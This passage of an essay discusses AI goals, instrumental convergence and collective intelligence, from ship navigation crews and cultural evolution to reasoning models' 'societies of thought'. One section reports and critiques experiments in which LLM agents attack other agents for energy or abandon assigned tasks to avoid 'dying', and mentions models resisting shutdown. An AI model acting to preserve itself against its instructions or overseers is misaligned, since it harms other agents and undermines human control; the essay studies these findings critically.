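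Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses are consistent, because the first concerns final goals and the second instrumental goals. A machine that counts sand and one that calculates the digits of pi have different final goals, but both need electricity. Intelligence could be compatible with any goal and still require one, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't refute Sutton. The thesis is also about which goals are possible, not which goals a given training method is likely to produce.

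LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status. Among other intelligent animals, orangutans live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance, while female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies. Zador and LeCun hold that intelligence provides the means to a goal but never the goal itself. Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, but AI systems did not go through it. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar point in a passage quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), calling goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself".

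This is a good answer to films in which a computer wants to rule because it has become clever enough, but it doesn't answer Omohundro, whose robot has no instincts and cares only about chess. LeCun's own plans for AI make Omohundro's argument more relevant. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun complains that a pure language model cannot plan. He wants a system that can work out a sequence of actions to reach a target state people give it. If the target is far enough in the future, such a system fits Bostrom's condition much better than a pure language model does.

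Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, contrasts language models with animals in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025), which he wrote after listening to Sutton's interview. Sutton wants machines that learn from experience as a squirrel does. According to Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy replies that animals do not start from nothing, because evolution has already given them much of their ability. In an October 2025 interview quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy said that laboratories are "not doing training by evolution" but by imitating humans and what they have put on the internet. He calls the resulting models ghosts. That December he added that evolution shaped human brains for a tribe's survival in the jungle, whereas laboratories shape language models to imitate text and collect rewards.

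Karpathy suggests that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds, in a line from the essay that Hua quotes in *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*. He does not consider ghosts inferior, but he thinks engineers could and should make them somewhat more like animals over time.

His contrast is a reason to doubt that a language model has anything like hunger by default. But it also exposes a gap in Zador and LeCun's argument. The people who wrote the training text did evolve, and they wrote a great deal about escaping death. A network that learns to imitate them may learn to act as if it wanted to live. In 2012, Bostrom suggested that a digital copy of a human brain might keep the person's motivations. Text captures much less of a person than such a copy would, so only an experiment can show how much of the wish to live it passes on.

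### Language models that must gather energy or die

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language model agents in a simulated world, a 30-by-30 grid, where they died if they ran out of energy. An agent used 2 units of energy to move one step and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 by moving onto a food source. Agents could also send messages, give energy to others, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

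When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of an intrinsic reproductive drive. However, the instructions listed reproduction among the few available actions, and each agent's status report named its parent and descendants. These cues could easily lead a model with no drive to reproduce.

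Masumori and Ikegami then tested eight models under scarcity. Two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and it could gain up to 20 more by killing the other. Some pairs searched for food together until both agents died. Other agents attacked, and one first sent its neighbour the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." The researchers also repeated the test with an added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

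In a separate experiment, the agent's instructions were to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The agent had a safe route in one version but had to cross poison in the other, where its instructions included a warning that it would "die soon" if it stepped there. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked, shared energy or carried on with the task.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Pursued the treasure, safe path | Pursued the treasure, poison |
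|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Four of the eight models pursued the treasure in only a third of the trials with poison, although GPT-4o-mini had pursued it in only half of the trials without poison. Three models never gave up the pursuit. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have survival instincts, and that larger models are more aggressive. Their table does not support the claim about size, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, attacked in half of its trials.

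The samples are also small. The percentages and their reported spread are consistent with six trials per model in each condition, so GPT-4o's fall from 83% to 17% would be a fall from five attacks to one. If the sentence about the game made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up by chance about 8% of the time. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

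### Imitation, instrumental goal or drive

Masumori and Ikegami favour imitation as the source of this behaviour. Human writing is full of reasoning about survival, and the models learned to copy it. This fits the reproduction result well, because spending 150 units on offspring does nothing for an agent's own survival, but living things reproduce in nearly every text about them. It also fits GPT-4o's response to the sentence about the game, since people in stories about games behave differently from people in stories about starvation.

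Masumori and Ikegami interpret that response differently. They suggest that GPT-4o attacked less when told the scenario was a game because its earlier attacks came from a genuine survival instinct. This is somewhat plausible, since people also stop being afraid when they learn that a danger is not real. But GPT-4o was in no danger in either version. Its attacks could protect only the agent, a character described in one paragraph of instructions. When an agent "died", the simulation removed it from the grid, and nothing happened to the network that had been choosing its moves.

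Imitation is hard to test as an explanation because it fits almost any result. People have written about both murderers and martyrs, so a model that kills for food and a model that gives its food away can both be imitating human text. To test the idea, someone would have to predict in advance which wording makes a model protect itself.

An instrumental goal explains less of the behaviour. The agents in the scarcity test had no task, so they had no goal that survival would help them reach. If the models had guessed that whoever wrote the rules wanted them to last as long as possible, telling them that they were players should have made them try harder to win, but none of the eight attacked more often. The explanation fits the poison test even worse. An agent that cared only about the treasure would enter the poison, because it might reach the treasure before dying but could not reach it by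 turning back. Some of the agents may have been looking for a way round, though, since GPT-4o made an average of 11 sideways or backward moves near the poison.

A drive to survive should affect behaviour in different situations. GPT-4o protected itself in both experiments, but most of the other models were inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half of its trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away while it was starving, but usually avoided the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro could still have a weak drive that instructions override, as orders override a soldier's fear. Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because nobody had told it to share.

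A model could have acquired a drive through imitation, so the two explanations don't exclude each other. A drive would differ from mere imitation in how far the tendency persists. An experimenter could describe the same rules without mentioning life or death, calling energy a counter and leaving out parents and offspring. The experimenter could also set a task that an agent completes by letting its counter reach zero. If the models are only following the story, they should stop protecting themselves when the rules are described without it. If survival is an instrumental goal, they should let the counter run out when the task requires it, whereas a drive would make them resist even then.

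Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or simply "attack". But every version of the rules they report included death, and the status report still counted the steps an agent had "survived". Researchers have also reported models that resist being switched off, and the same three explanations apply there.

The simulation gives no evidence that a model needs a survival drive to be capable. GPT-4.1 was good at staying alive, collecting nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps when it foraged alone. But it never attacked another agent, and it went through the poison every time its instructions required it.

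## Ship crews, cultures and teams as intelligent groups

Psychologists usually test one person at a time, and arguments about goals and drives usually concern a single mind. But people do much of their most demanding work together, using instruments that other people designed. If a group does the work, testing each member separately may miss part of why the group succeeds.

The best-known study of this possibility took place on the bridge of a US Navy ship. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist, began it in 1984 while working for the navy as a civilian scientist. Hutchins (1995) recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* that he set out to study how individuals think outside the laboratory. He realised only after his first period at sea how much of the thinking the crew divided among themselves.

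### How the crew finds the ship's position

One person usually does the navigation on the open sea. Near a port the calculations can be too much for one person, and a team takes over, as Hutchins (1993), in *Learning to navigate*, explains. On the ship he calls the Palau, up to ten people worked out the position about every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the procedure:

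1. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, find three landmarks that the team has already chosen. They look through an alidade, a telescopic sight that also shows the landmark's compass direction, or bearing.
2. They report the bearings over a telephone line to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. The plotter sets each bearing on a hoey, an instrument like a protractor, and draws a line on the chart through the landmark.
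4. The ship is where the lines cross.

If a lighthouse is due north of the ship and a tower is due east, the ship must be directly south of the lighthouse and directly west of the tower. Only one point on the chart meets both conditions. A line drawn from a third landmark should pass through the same point, but small errors usually make the three lines form a triangle, and a large triangle is a sign that someone has made a mistake. If a landmark is five nautical miles away, misreading its bearing by one degree moves the line by about 160 metres at the ship.

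Hutchins calls this process a computation, meaning that people and instruments create, transform and pass on representations. The direction of the lighthouse is first an angle in the alidade, then a spoken number, a written number, an angle on the hoey and finally a line on the chart. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* quotes Hutchins as saying that each step is trivial for the person who does it, but that in the right order "these trivial transformations constitute the computation of the ship's position". Senior members of the team understand the whole procedure, but nobody follows everything happening at any one moment.

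The instruments also change what people have to do in their heads. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 3*, a course guide to the book, explains that people can use different mixes of mental and physical resources to calculate speed from the distance covered in a set time. Suppose a ship travels 1,500 yards in three minutes. Someone could multiply by 20 to get 30,000 yards an hour, then divide by 2,000, roughly the number of yards in a nautical mile, to get 15 knots. Sailors know that with a three-minute interval they can drop two zeros from the distance and get the same answer. The rule replaces a multiplication and a division with an easier task, without making anyone better at arithmetic, and Hutchins thinks navigation tools generally work this way.

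He concludes that a group can have abilities that nobody could predict from those of its members, because a group's abilities also depend on how it is organised. In his computer simulations, more communication between members did not always help. Suppose nine people are trying to tell which of two lighthouses they are looking at, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently and then vote, the majority will be right 73% of the time. If eight of them agree with whoever speaks first, the group will be right only 60% of the time, although its members are as able as before.

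### Whether the crew thinks, or only its members

Several philosophers accept Hutchins's description of the work but deny that the crew as a whole thinks. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa regard the procedure as computation but hold that all the thinking happens in people's brains. Ronald Giere calls the crew and its instruments a cognitive system because they produce knowledge. But in his account, as Blomberg summarises it, knowledge of the ship's position is in the heads of the plotter and perhaps one or two others, not on the chart.

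Robert Rupert objects that group minds are unnecessary. According to *Group Cognition & Explanatory Simplicity* (2012), he claims that whenever someone explains intelligent behaviour by a group mind, individual minds alone can also explain it. A crew finds its ship's position because one person reads a scale, another writes down the number and a third draws a line, and it is not clear what a group mind would add to this explanation.

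In *Recognizing group cognition*, Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) argue that groups can have particular mental abilities, such as memory and problem solving. In one of their examples, 106 people played a game in 18 groups. Each player entered a number between 0 and 50, and the group tried to make the sum match a hidden target. If five players learn that their total is 10 too low and each adds 10, the new total will be 40 too high. Over repeated games, some players learned to react strongly to such feedback while others hardly changed their numbers, and the groups improved partly because of this division of roles. Small groups did better than large ones.

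Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, answers that a group can solve a problem without being a thinker itself. When friends finish a crossword together, each contributes to the solution, and "we solved the crossword" doesn't imply an extra mind. Nor must a group have planned just because an individual would have had to plan to get the same result. If several people lift a piano that only a very strong person could lift alone, it doesn't follow that a very strong person was there.

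These objections are convincing against a group mind, but they do not show that individualism about intelligence is correct. Rupert could explain the nine sailors' two results by saying that they voted in one case and followed the first speaker in the other. That explanation involves no entity beyond the individual sailors, but it depends on how they communicate, which nobody could learn by testing them separately. A crew can therefore be more capable than its members' scores would suggest without having a mind of its own.

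The navy study illustrates Hutchins's view but does not prove it. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) calls distributed cognition a perspective on all thinking, and describes even a single brain as a distributed system. He says this perspective "makes no empirical claims", but researchers can still test specific claims within it, such as whether a crew makes fewer errors when two people check the same bearing.

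One could also object that the crew only followed a routine, and that the real intelligence belonged to the people who invented the charts and instruments. Bruno Latour, who reviewed the book, replies that historians of science have found much the same division of work behind famous discoveries. Even the landmarks at the entrance to San Diego harbour were there partly because mapmakers and engineers had put them there for navigators. Hutchins regards the gradual accumulation of knowledge in such tools as a cognitive process in its own right, which would mean that the group that finds the ship's position includes people who died centuries ago.

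### Explorers who died where others lived

Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna have developed this idea into a theory of human evolution. They argue that our ancestors' brains grew largely because larger brains helped people learn from each other. They call a population whose members do this a collective brain, and it can build up techniques that no member could have invented alone. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) attribute new techniques mainly to luck, small improvements, and people combining existing ideas. All three become more likely when more people exchange ideas.

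Henrich's best-known evidence comes from three explorers, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King, who ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves, but grew weaker however much they ate. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that reduced the danger. Burke and Wills died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived.

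The Yandruwandha had inherited a method that worked, and they did not need to know about vitamins to use it. The explorers were not stupid, but they had only a few weeks to discover a method while starving. This is a good argument against the idea that a clever person can work out how to live anywhere. It explains less about how the method arose, since someone must have tried each step for the first time.

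Such stories also have other explanations. In 1848 about 105 men from John Franklin's expedition abandoned their ships in the Canadian Arctic and died in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. The men lacked Inuit skills, but so many people in one place might have starved even with those skills. Henrich also chose cases in which explorers failed, so his examples show that inherited knowledge can be decisive, but not how often it is.

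### Population size and complex tools

Henrich's 2004 model explains why the number of people who learn from each other might matter. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better through luck or insight. If N people learn, the average skill changes in each generation by

β(0.577 + ln N) − α

where α is how far the typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much the copies vary, and ln is the natural logarithm. A larger population makes it more likely that someone will surpass the original, and the next generation will then copy that person.

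A skill stays at the same level when the two parts of the formula are equal. If α is seven times β, this requires about 620 people. A harder skill, for which α is nine times β, requires about 4,550. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep improving at the easier skill and slowly get worse at the harder one, with no change in anyone's natural ability. Because the formula uses the logarithm of population size, growing from 1,000 people to 10,000 helps as much as growing from 10,000 to 100,000.

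In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies in Oceania. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations generally had more kinds, but Tikopia, with 1,500 people, had 22, and the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000, had only 19. Ten societies are too few to rule out other causes, such as differences in what people could catch.

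Experiments make it easier to separate the causes. In 2014 Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues asked 100 people to recreate a picture with image-editing software they did not know. The participants were split between two conditions, each with ten "generations" of five people, and wrote instructions for the next generation. In one condition each learner saw the work and instructions of one person from the previous generation, and in the other each learner saw those of all five.

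People with five teachers improved over the ten generations, while those with one did not. By the end, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one. In a second experiment, which started with people trained to be experts at tying knots, learners with one teacher lost the skill faster than learners with five.

These results support Henrich's model, although the experiments varied the number of teachers, not the size of the population. People in a large country who each learn only from their parents would be closer to the one-teacher condition. The task probably matters too. In 2010, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had people build paper aeroplanes and found no advantage for larger groups. A person can learn much of what makes a paper aeroplane fly by looking at one good example, which leaves less for extra teachers to add.

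### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich first applied his model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there. They made about two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than people on the mainland. They had no bone tools and did not eat fish with scales, although archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones at older Tasmanian sites. Henrich argued that the islanders lost difficult skills because too few people were left to learn from each other.

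Critics think the Tasmanians may have stopped doing these things because they no longer needed to. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment than on their numbers, and that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for theirs. They may have used bone points to sew skins during a colder period. Seals and shellfish may have given them more food for their effort than fish did.

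Krist Vaesen and three colleagues extended the criticism in 2016. They argued that the models assume people can find and copy the best expert in the whole population, whereas children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents and other relatives. They also found the evidence from other societies inconsistent. Henrich and several colleagues replied that the effect does not depend on copying only the best expert, and that the critics had set aside much of the evidence.

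Tasmania alone cannot settle the dispute, because isolation and a changing environment could both have led people to give up the same tools. The best evidence for Henrich would be the loss of a difficult skill that was clearly still useful, while easier skills survived. His general claim does not depend on this case, since the experiments also support it. Neither explanation requires the Tasmanians to have been less intelligent than people on the mainland, so it would be a mistake to infer individual ability from the complexity of people's tools.

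### A general factor for teams

Inherited knowledge takes generations to build up, but small teams can differ in ability within an afternoon. Anita Woolley and four colleagues (2010) asked whether some teams do better than others across different kinds of task, as some people do across different mental tests. They put 120 people into 40 groups of three and gave each group five kinds of task: thinking of ideas, solving visual puzzles, judging a moral problem, planning a shopping trip and typing a text together.

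Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, and the first factor, which Woolley and colleagues called c for collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variance in scores. That share would be 20% for five unrelated tasks and about 42% for five tasks that all correlated at exactly 0.28. A group's c predicted how well it played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52, compared with only 0.18 for its members' average intelligence.

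In a second study, with 579 people in 152 groups of two to five, the first factor accounted for 44% of the variance. It predicted performance on a building task less well, with a correlation of 0.28. The table shows how c correlated with several features of the groups in the combined studies.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
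| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Inequality in how often members spoke | −0.41 |

The researchers measured social sensitivity by showing people photographs of eyes and asking what the person was feeling. Women tended to do better on this test, which largely explained why groups with more women had a higher c. The figure for speaking comes from fewer groups, those whose conversations the researchers had recorded.

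The difference between 0.26 and 0.15 is small, though newspapers liked the idea that sensitivity matters more than intelligence. Squaring the correlations shows that social sensitivity accounted for about 7% of the variance in c and average intelligence for about 2%. Averaging also makes the effect of intelligence harder to detect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of randomly chosen groups of three have a standard deviation of only 8.7. Groups therefore differ less in intelligence than individuals do, so other influences account for more of the variation in their performance.

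In contrast to Woolley and colleagues, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found in three studies with 312 people that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group intelligence, and for all of them in a statistical model that corrected for measurement error. They found no benefit from having more women in a group or from members speaking more equally. People with higher IQs also did better on the eyes test, so a group's social sensitivity may partly be a sign of its members' general ability. However, their samples were smaller than Woolley's, and an estimate of 100% from a few hundred people should not be taken literally.

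Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) questioned whether c exists. They reanalysed data from earlier studies and argued that a single factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks. They also showed that positive correlations can appear if a few groups make little effort. For example, if three bored groups do badly at everything, their scores will make all the tasks correlate, even if the remaining groups show no general ability.

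Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) did the largest analysis, combining 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and it predicted performance on tasks they hadn't used to measure it. How well the members worked together predicted c better than their individual skill did. The analysis is strong evidence that the correlations are real, but weaker evidence about their cause. The quality of a group's cooperation is much closer to its results than a test its members took beforehand, so it should predict them better. Two of the five researchers, Woolley and Thomas Malone, also belonged to the original team.

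In another analysis from 2021, Luke Rowe, John Hattie and Robert Hester pooled eight samples with 857 groups and found an average correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on a separate task, half the figure for draughts in the first study. A manager who used c to choose a team would do somewhat better than chance, but would often choose the wrong one.

Like g, the factor c need not be a single cause of success. One group may do well because its members are clever, another because they listen to each other, and a third because they try hard.

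### Individual ability and inherited knowledge

Differences between individuals are still real. A bearing taker who often misreads the scale will give the crew the wrong position for the ship, and a better one will improve the crew's results. Bates and Gupta's findings suggest that groups of clever people tend to be clever. If all the crews in a fleet have the same charts, instruments and training, testing their members could help to predict which crews will do best.

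The same test would be nearly useless for comparing a crew from 1984 with one from 1484. Even if both crews had identical scores, the later one would find its position far more accurately because it had inherited gyrocompasses, accurate charts and a procedure for using them. An IQ score only compares people of the same age, so it leaves out the knowledge those people share, which accounts for most of the difference between the two crews.

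A person's score therefore does not measure what a civilisation can do. This supports Cave's objection to crediting all of civilisation to human intelligence, and critics of superintelligence have made the same point. Individual ability still contributes, since a less able person with the same books might not have invented the gyrocompass. But someone as able as its inventor could not have invented it in 1484, because others had yet to develop the electric motors and the theory of rotating bodies it required.

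## Whether a language model is one mind or the product of many

Language models depend on inherited knowledge at least as much as a ship's crew does, because most of their knowledge comes from text that millions of people wrote. One group of scholars concludes that a model is a new way for people to use each other's knowledge, not a mind. Another group thinks a model's reasoning resembles a discussion between several people, and that future AI will be more like a society than a single mind. The sociologist James Evans of the University of Chicago belongs to both groups.

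### Print, markets and card catalogues

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Evans and Shalizi, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to see large models primarily as intelligent agents. Henry Farrell is a political scientist, Alison Gopnik is a developmental psychologist, and Cosma Shalizi is the statistician who criticised the g factor.

"Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies" compares the models to two older kinds of technology. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, give people access to what others have recorded. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, condense what many people know or want into a form that others can act on. If frost destroys a coffee harvest, the price rises, and a café owner on another continent buys less coffee without hearing about the frost. Prices and a model's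 summary of its training text both leave out most of the detail, but both are useful. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

The Templeton Foundation reports that Gopnik compares a language model to the soup in the folk tale of stone soup. Villagers add carrots, onions and chicken to a pot of water and stones, and the soup turns out well because of what they put in.

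Shalizi (2025) is blunter in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. He calls the models a new form of information retrieval, without beliefs, desires or even the simple goal of a thermostat. To him, worrying that they will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to one person and dies with them, and intellect, which is a common store. The alphabet is part of that store, and millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Shalizi thinks the models offer stored intellect. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 follow-up to the *Science* article, still calls it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

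These writers' claim about where the models' abilities come from is well supported. On what the models lack, Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that people and other animals can perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and devise new goals. They said all AI systems were very far from this, though they saw no reason in principle why one could not get there. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unexplained games by acting and observing the results. This requires all of those abilities except devising new goals, though only in a very small world. The comparison with print and markets still explains where a model's knowledge comes from, but it no longer covers everything the models do.

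### People also learn from culture

People also get most of their knowledge from others, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) makes an argument that could support this reply, although it is not directed at Farrell and colleagues. It argues that language makes both people and machines more capable because words contain abstractions that earlier speakers worked out. Hardly anyone could invent number words, but children learn them easily. Adults who never learned any struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even in a society where everyone else counts.

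Lupyan and colleagues also cite deaf children who grew up without a conventional sign language and had difficulty with spatial reasoning and with working out what others believe. Some people who lose language after a stroke do worse on reasoning tests that use no words.

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues disagree. They found that the brain regions that process sentences are not active when people do arithmetic or think about other people's beliefs, and concluded that language is for communication rather than thought. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language could have helped to build an ability that later works without it. This would explain why stroke patients who lose language can usually still work out what others believe. For machines, the best test would be to compare similar networks trained with and without language. Lupyan and colleagues predict that those trained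 without it would have trouble with analogies and with other people's beliefs.

If they are right, learning from culture cannot be what separates a model from a mind. Farrell and colleagues could answer that people also innovate, since someone had to invent the number words. But most people never invent anything like that, so innovation on that scale is too demanding a test for having a mind. A more reasonable test is whether someone can discover and correct errors in inherited knowledge, as a driver does when the map shows a bridge that has since collapsed. A programming agent does something similar when it learns from an error message that its manual is out of date, although it may have forgotten this by the next day.

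*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that the models reliably pass on information that people have justified, but cannot justify it themselves by reflecting on the reasons. This is a concern for anyone who relies on a model's word. But if understanding requires this kind of justification, it is too strict a test for a mind, because people also act on knowledge they cannot justify. For example, the Yandruwandha prepared nardoo safely without knowing about vitamin B1.

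### The argument that intelligence is plural

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence by nature consists of interaction between different perspectives, and that human intelligence is already collective. As evidence, they cite the finding that primates' intelligence increased with the size of their social groups, and the way language, writing and law let people build on what others had learned. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and write that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

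They conclude that more powerful AI will come from building richer societies of people and AI agents, rather than one enormous mind. This doesn't follow from the history alone. People may have needed groups partly because a single brain has little memory, cannot be copied and can share its contents only by slow means such as speech. Engineers can give a machine more memory and copy it in minutes, so they may have less need to divide the work. The example of the scribe is also weaker evidence than they suggest, because although an accounting system can handle more grain records than any scribe could remember, the scribe could do many other things, such as cook, argue and raise children.

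Evans's positions are not easy to reconcile. According to the *Science* article, large models are not intelligent agents, but Evans and colleagues expect most of the "socially intelligent minds" of the future to be non-biological. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) again say that AI systems are not best modelled as humanlike minds, but they also describe a model as a new actor that changes the culture it came from. One can reconcile these claims by stressing the word "humanlike" or by using "mind" loosely. Either way, evidence that something like a society exists inside a model has to come from other sources.

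### Voices in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1

That evidence comes mainly from Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, whose co-authors include Evans and Agüera y Arcas. They gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and instruction following to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. They then compared the two models' text with that of similar models without this training.

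Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked for four signs of conversation in the text: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling opposed views. Its counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's. After a correction for text length, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points.

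Gemini also estimated how many voices each text contained, described their personalities and assigned every word to one of them. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a single sentence, Gemini found seven voices, including one that proposed alternatives and one that objected when a proposal added ideas that weren't in the original. To check the method, Kim, Lai and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 transcripts of human debates. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86, and it assigned 82% of the words correctly in debates with two speakers and 69% in debates with four.

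The check shows that Gemini can separate speakers in a debate. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show what Gemini would do with one person thinking aloud, who might write "Wait, that can't be right" and start again. Transcripts of people solving problems alone would be a better control. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the same kind of text without referring to voices, as one process with four phases: defining the problem, making a long first attempt, reconsidering it, and giving the final answer.

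To test whether the conversation affects accuracy, Kim, Lai and colleagues intervened in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Using a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into 32,768 features, they picked one that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They strengthened or weakened this feature while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model has to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, which it can do with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

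| Feature for surprise | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the feature doubled the accuracy and increased all four signs of conversation. Weakening it made the signs rarer but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, so the model's normal performance on these puzzles seems to have depended little on them. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random feature unrelated to conversation, so most of the gain was specific to the surprise feature. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results against the target much more often, and frequent checking helps solve these puzzles whether or not the reasoning involves more than one participant.

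In another experiment, the team trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on such puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and questions and disagreements became more common although the training didn't reward them. A version first trained on written dialogues improved faster than one first trained on monologues, reaching 38% instead of 28% after 40 training steps. A version trained on neither eventually caught up with the dialogue version. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the gap between the dialogue and monologue versions widened, and after 150 steps they scored 40% and 18% respectively.

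These are good reasons to think that this style of reasoning helps small models learn. But the dialogues probably contained more doubts and corrections than the monologues, and that difference may matter more than the number of speakers. A comparison with monologues that contained the same doubts and corrections would separate the two effects. Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy of the large models. The study supports a weaker claim, because its interventions were only on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

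### Whether several voices are several minds

A novelist who writes an argument between seven characters is still one person, and so is a chess player who plays both sides of a board. Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether the model's text is a discussion among a simulated group or one mind simulating a discussion, and they doubt that the distinction is clear.

People in a group, however, arrive with different information and can make independent mistakes, which is why a vote helped the nine sailors. Within one model's text, the same parameters produce every word, with all the earlier words available. A critic who appears on the second page has no private memory or separate training. The model can still benefit from playing the critic, as a writer benefits from imagining a hostile reader, but this is closer to one person being careful than to a second opinion.

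Separate copies of a model are more like a group. If engineers start two copies and give them different documents, each has information the other lacks until they exchange messages. But the copies have the same parameters and so share many weaknesses. If nine copies always failed on the same 40% of problems, a vote among them would be right 60% of the time, no better than one copy.

Whether to count a language model as one or many therefore depends on the question. A security team asking whether one trick will fool every copy should treat the copies as one model, while someone asking whether a secret has spread should count each running copy separately. Neither needs to count the characters portrayed in the text or decide whether any of them has a mind.

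The number of minds involved in a piece of reasoning can reveal little about it. Shalizi gives an example from January 1956, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written a program to prove theorems in logic but their computer had not arrived. They gave index cards with parts of the program to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, and each person carried out one part when called on. The group proved the theorems. The method was in the cards, and the children, aged nine to thirteen, did not need to understand it.

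### Single agents against groups

The practical side of the plural view is easier to test. If richer societies are the way to more powerful AI, groups of agents should outperform one agent with the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. (The lead author is Yubin Kim, not the Junsol Kim who studied reasoning models.) Under the paper's definition, a model that criticises its own reasoning is still a single agent.

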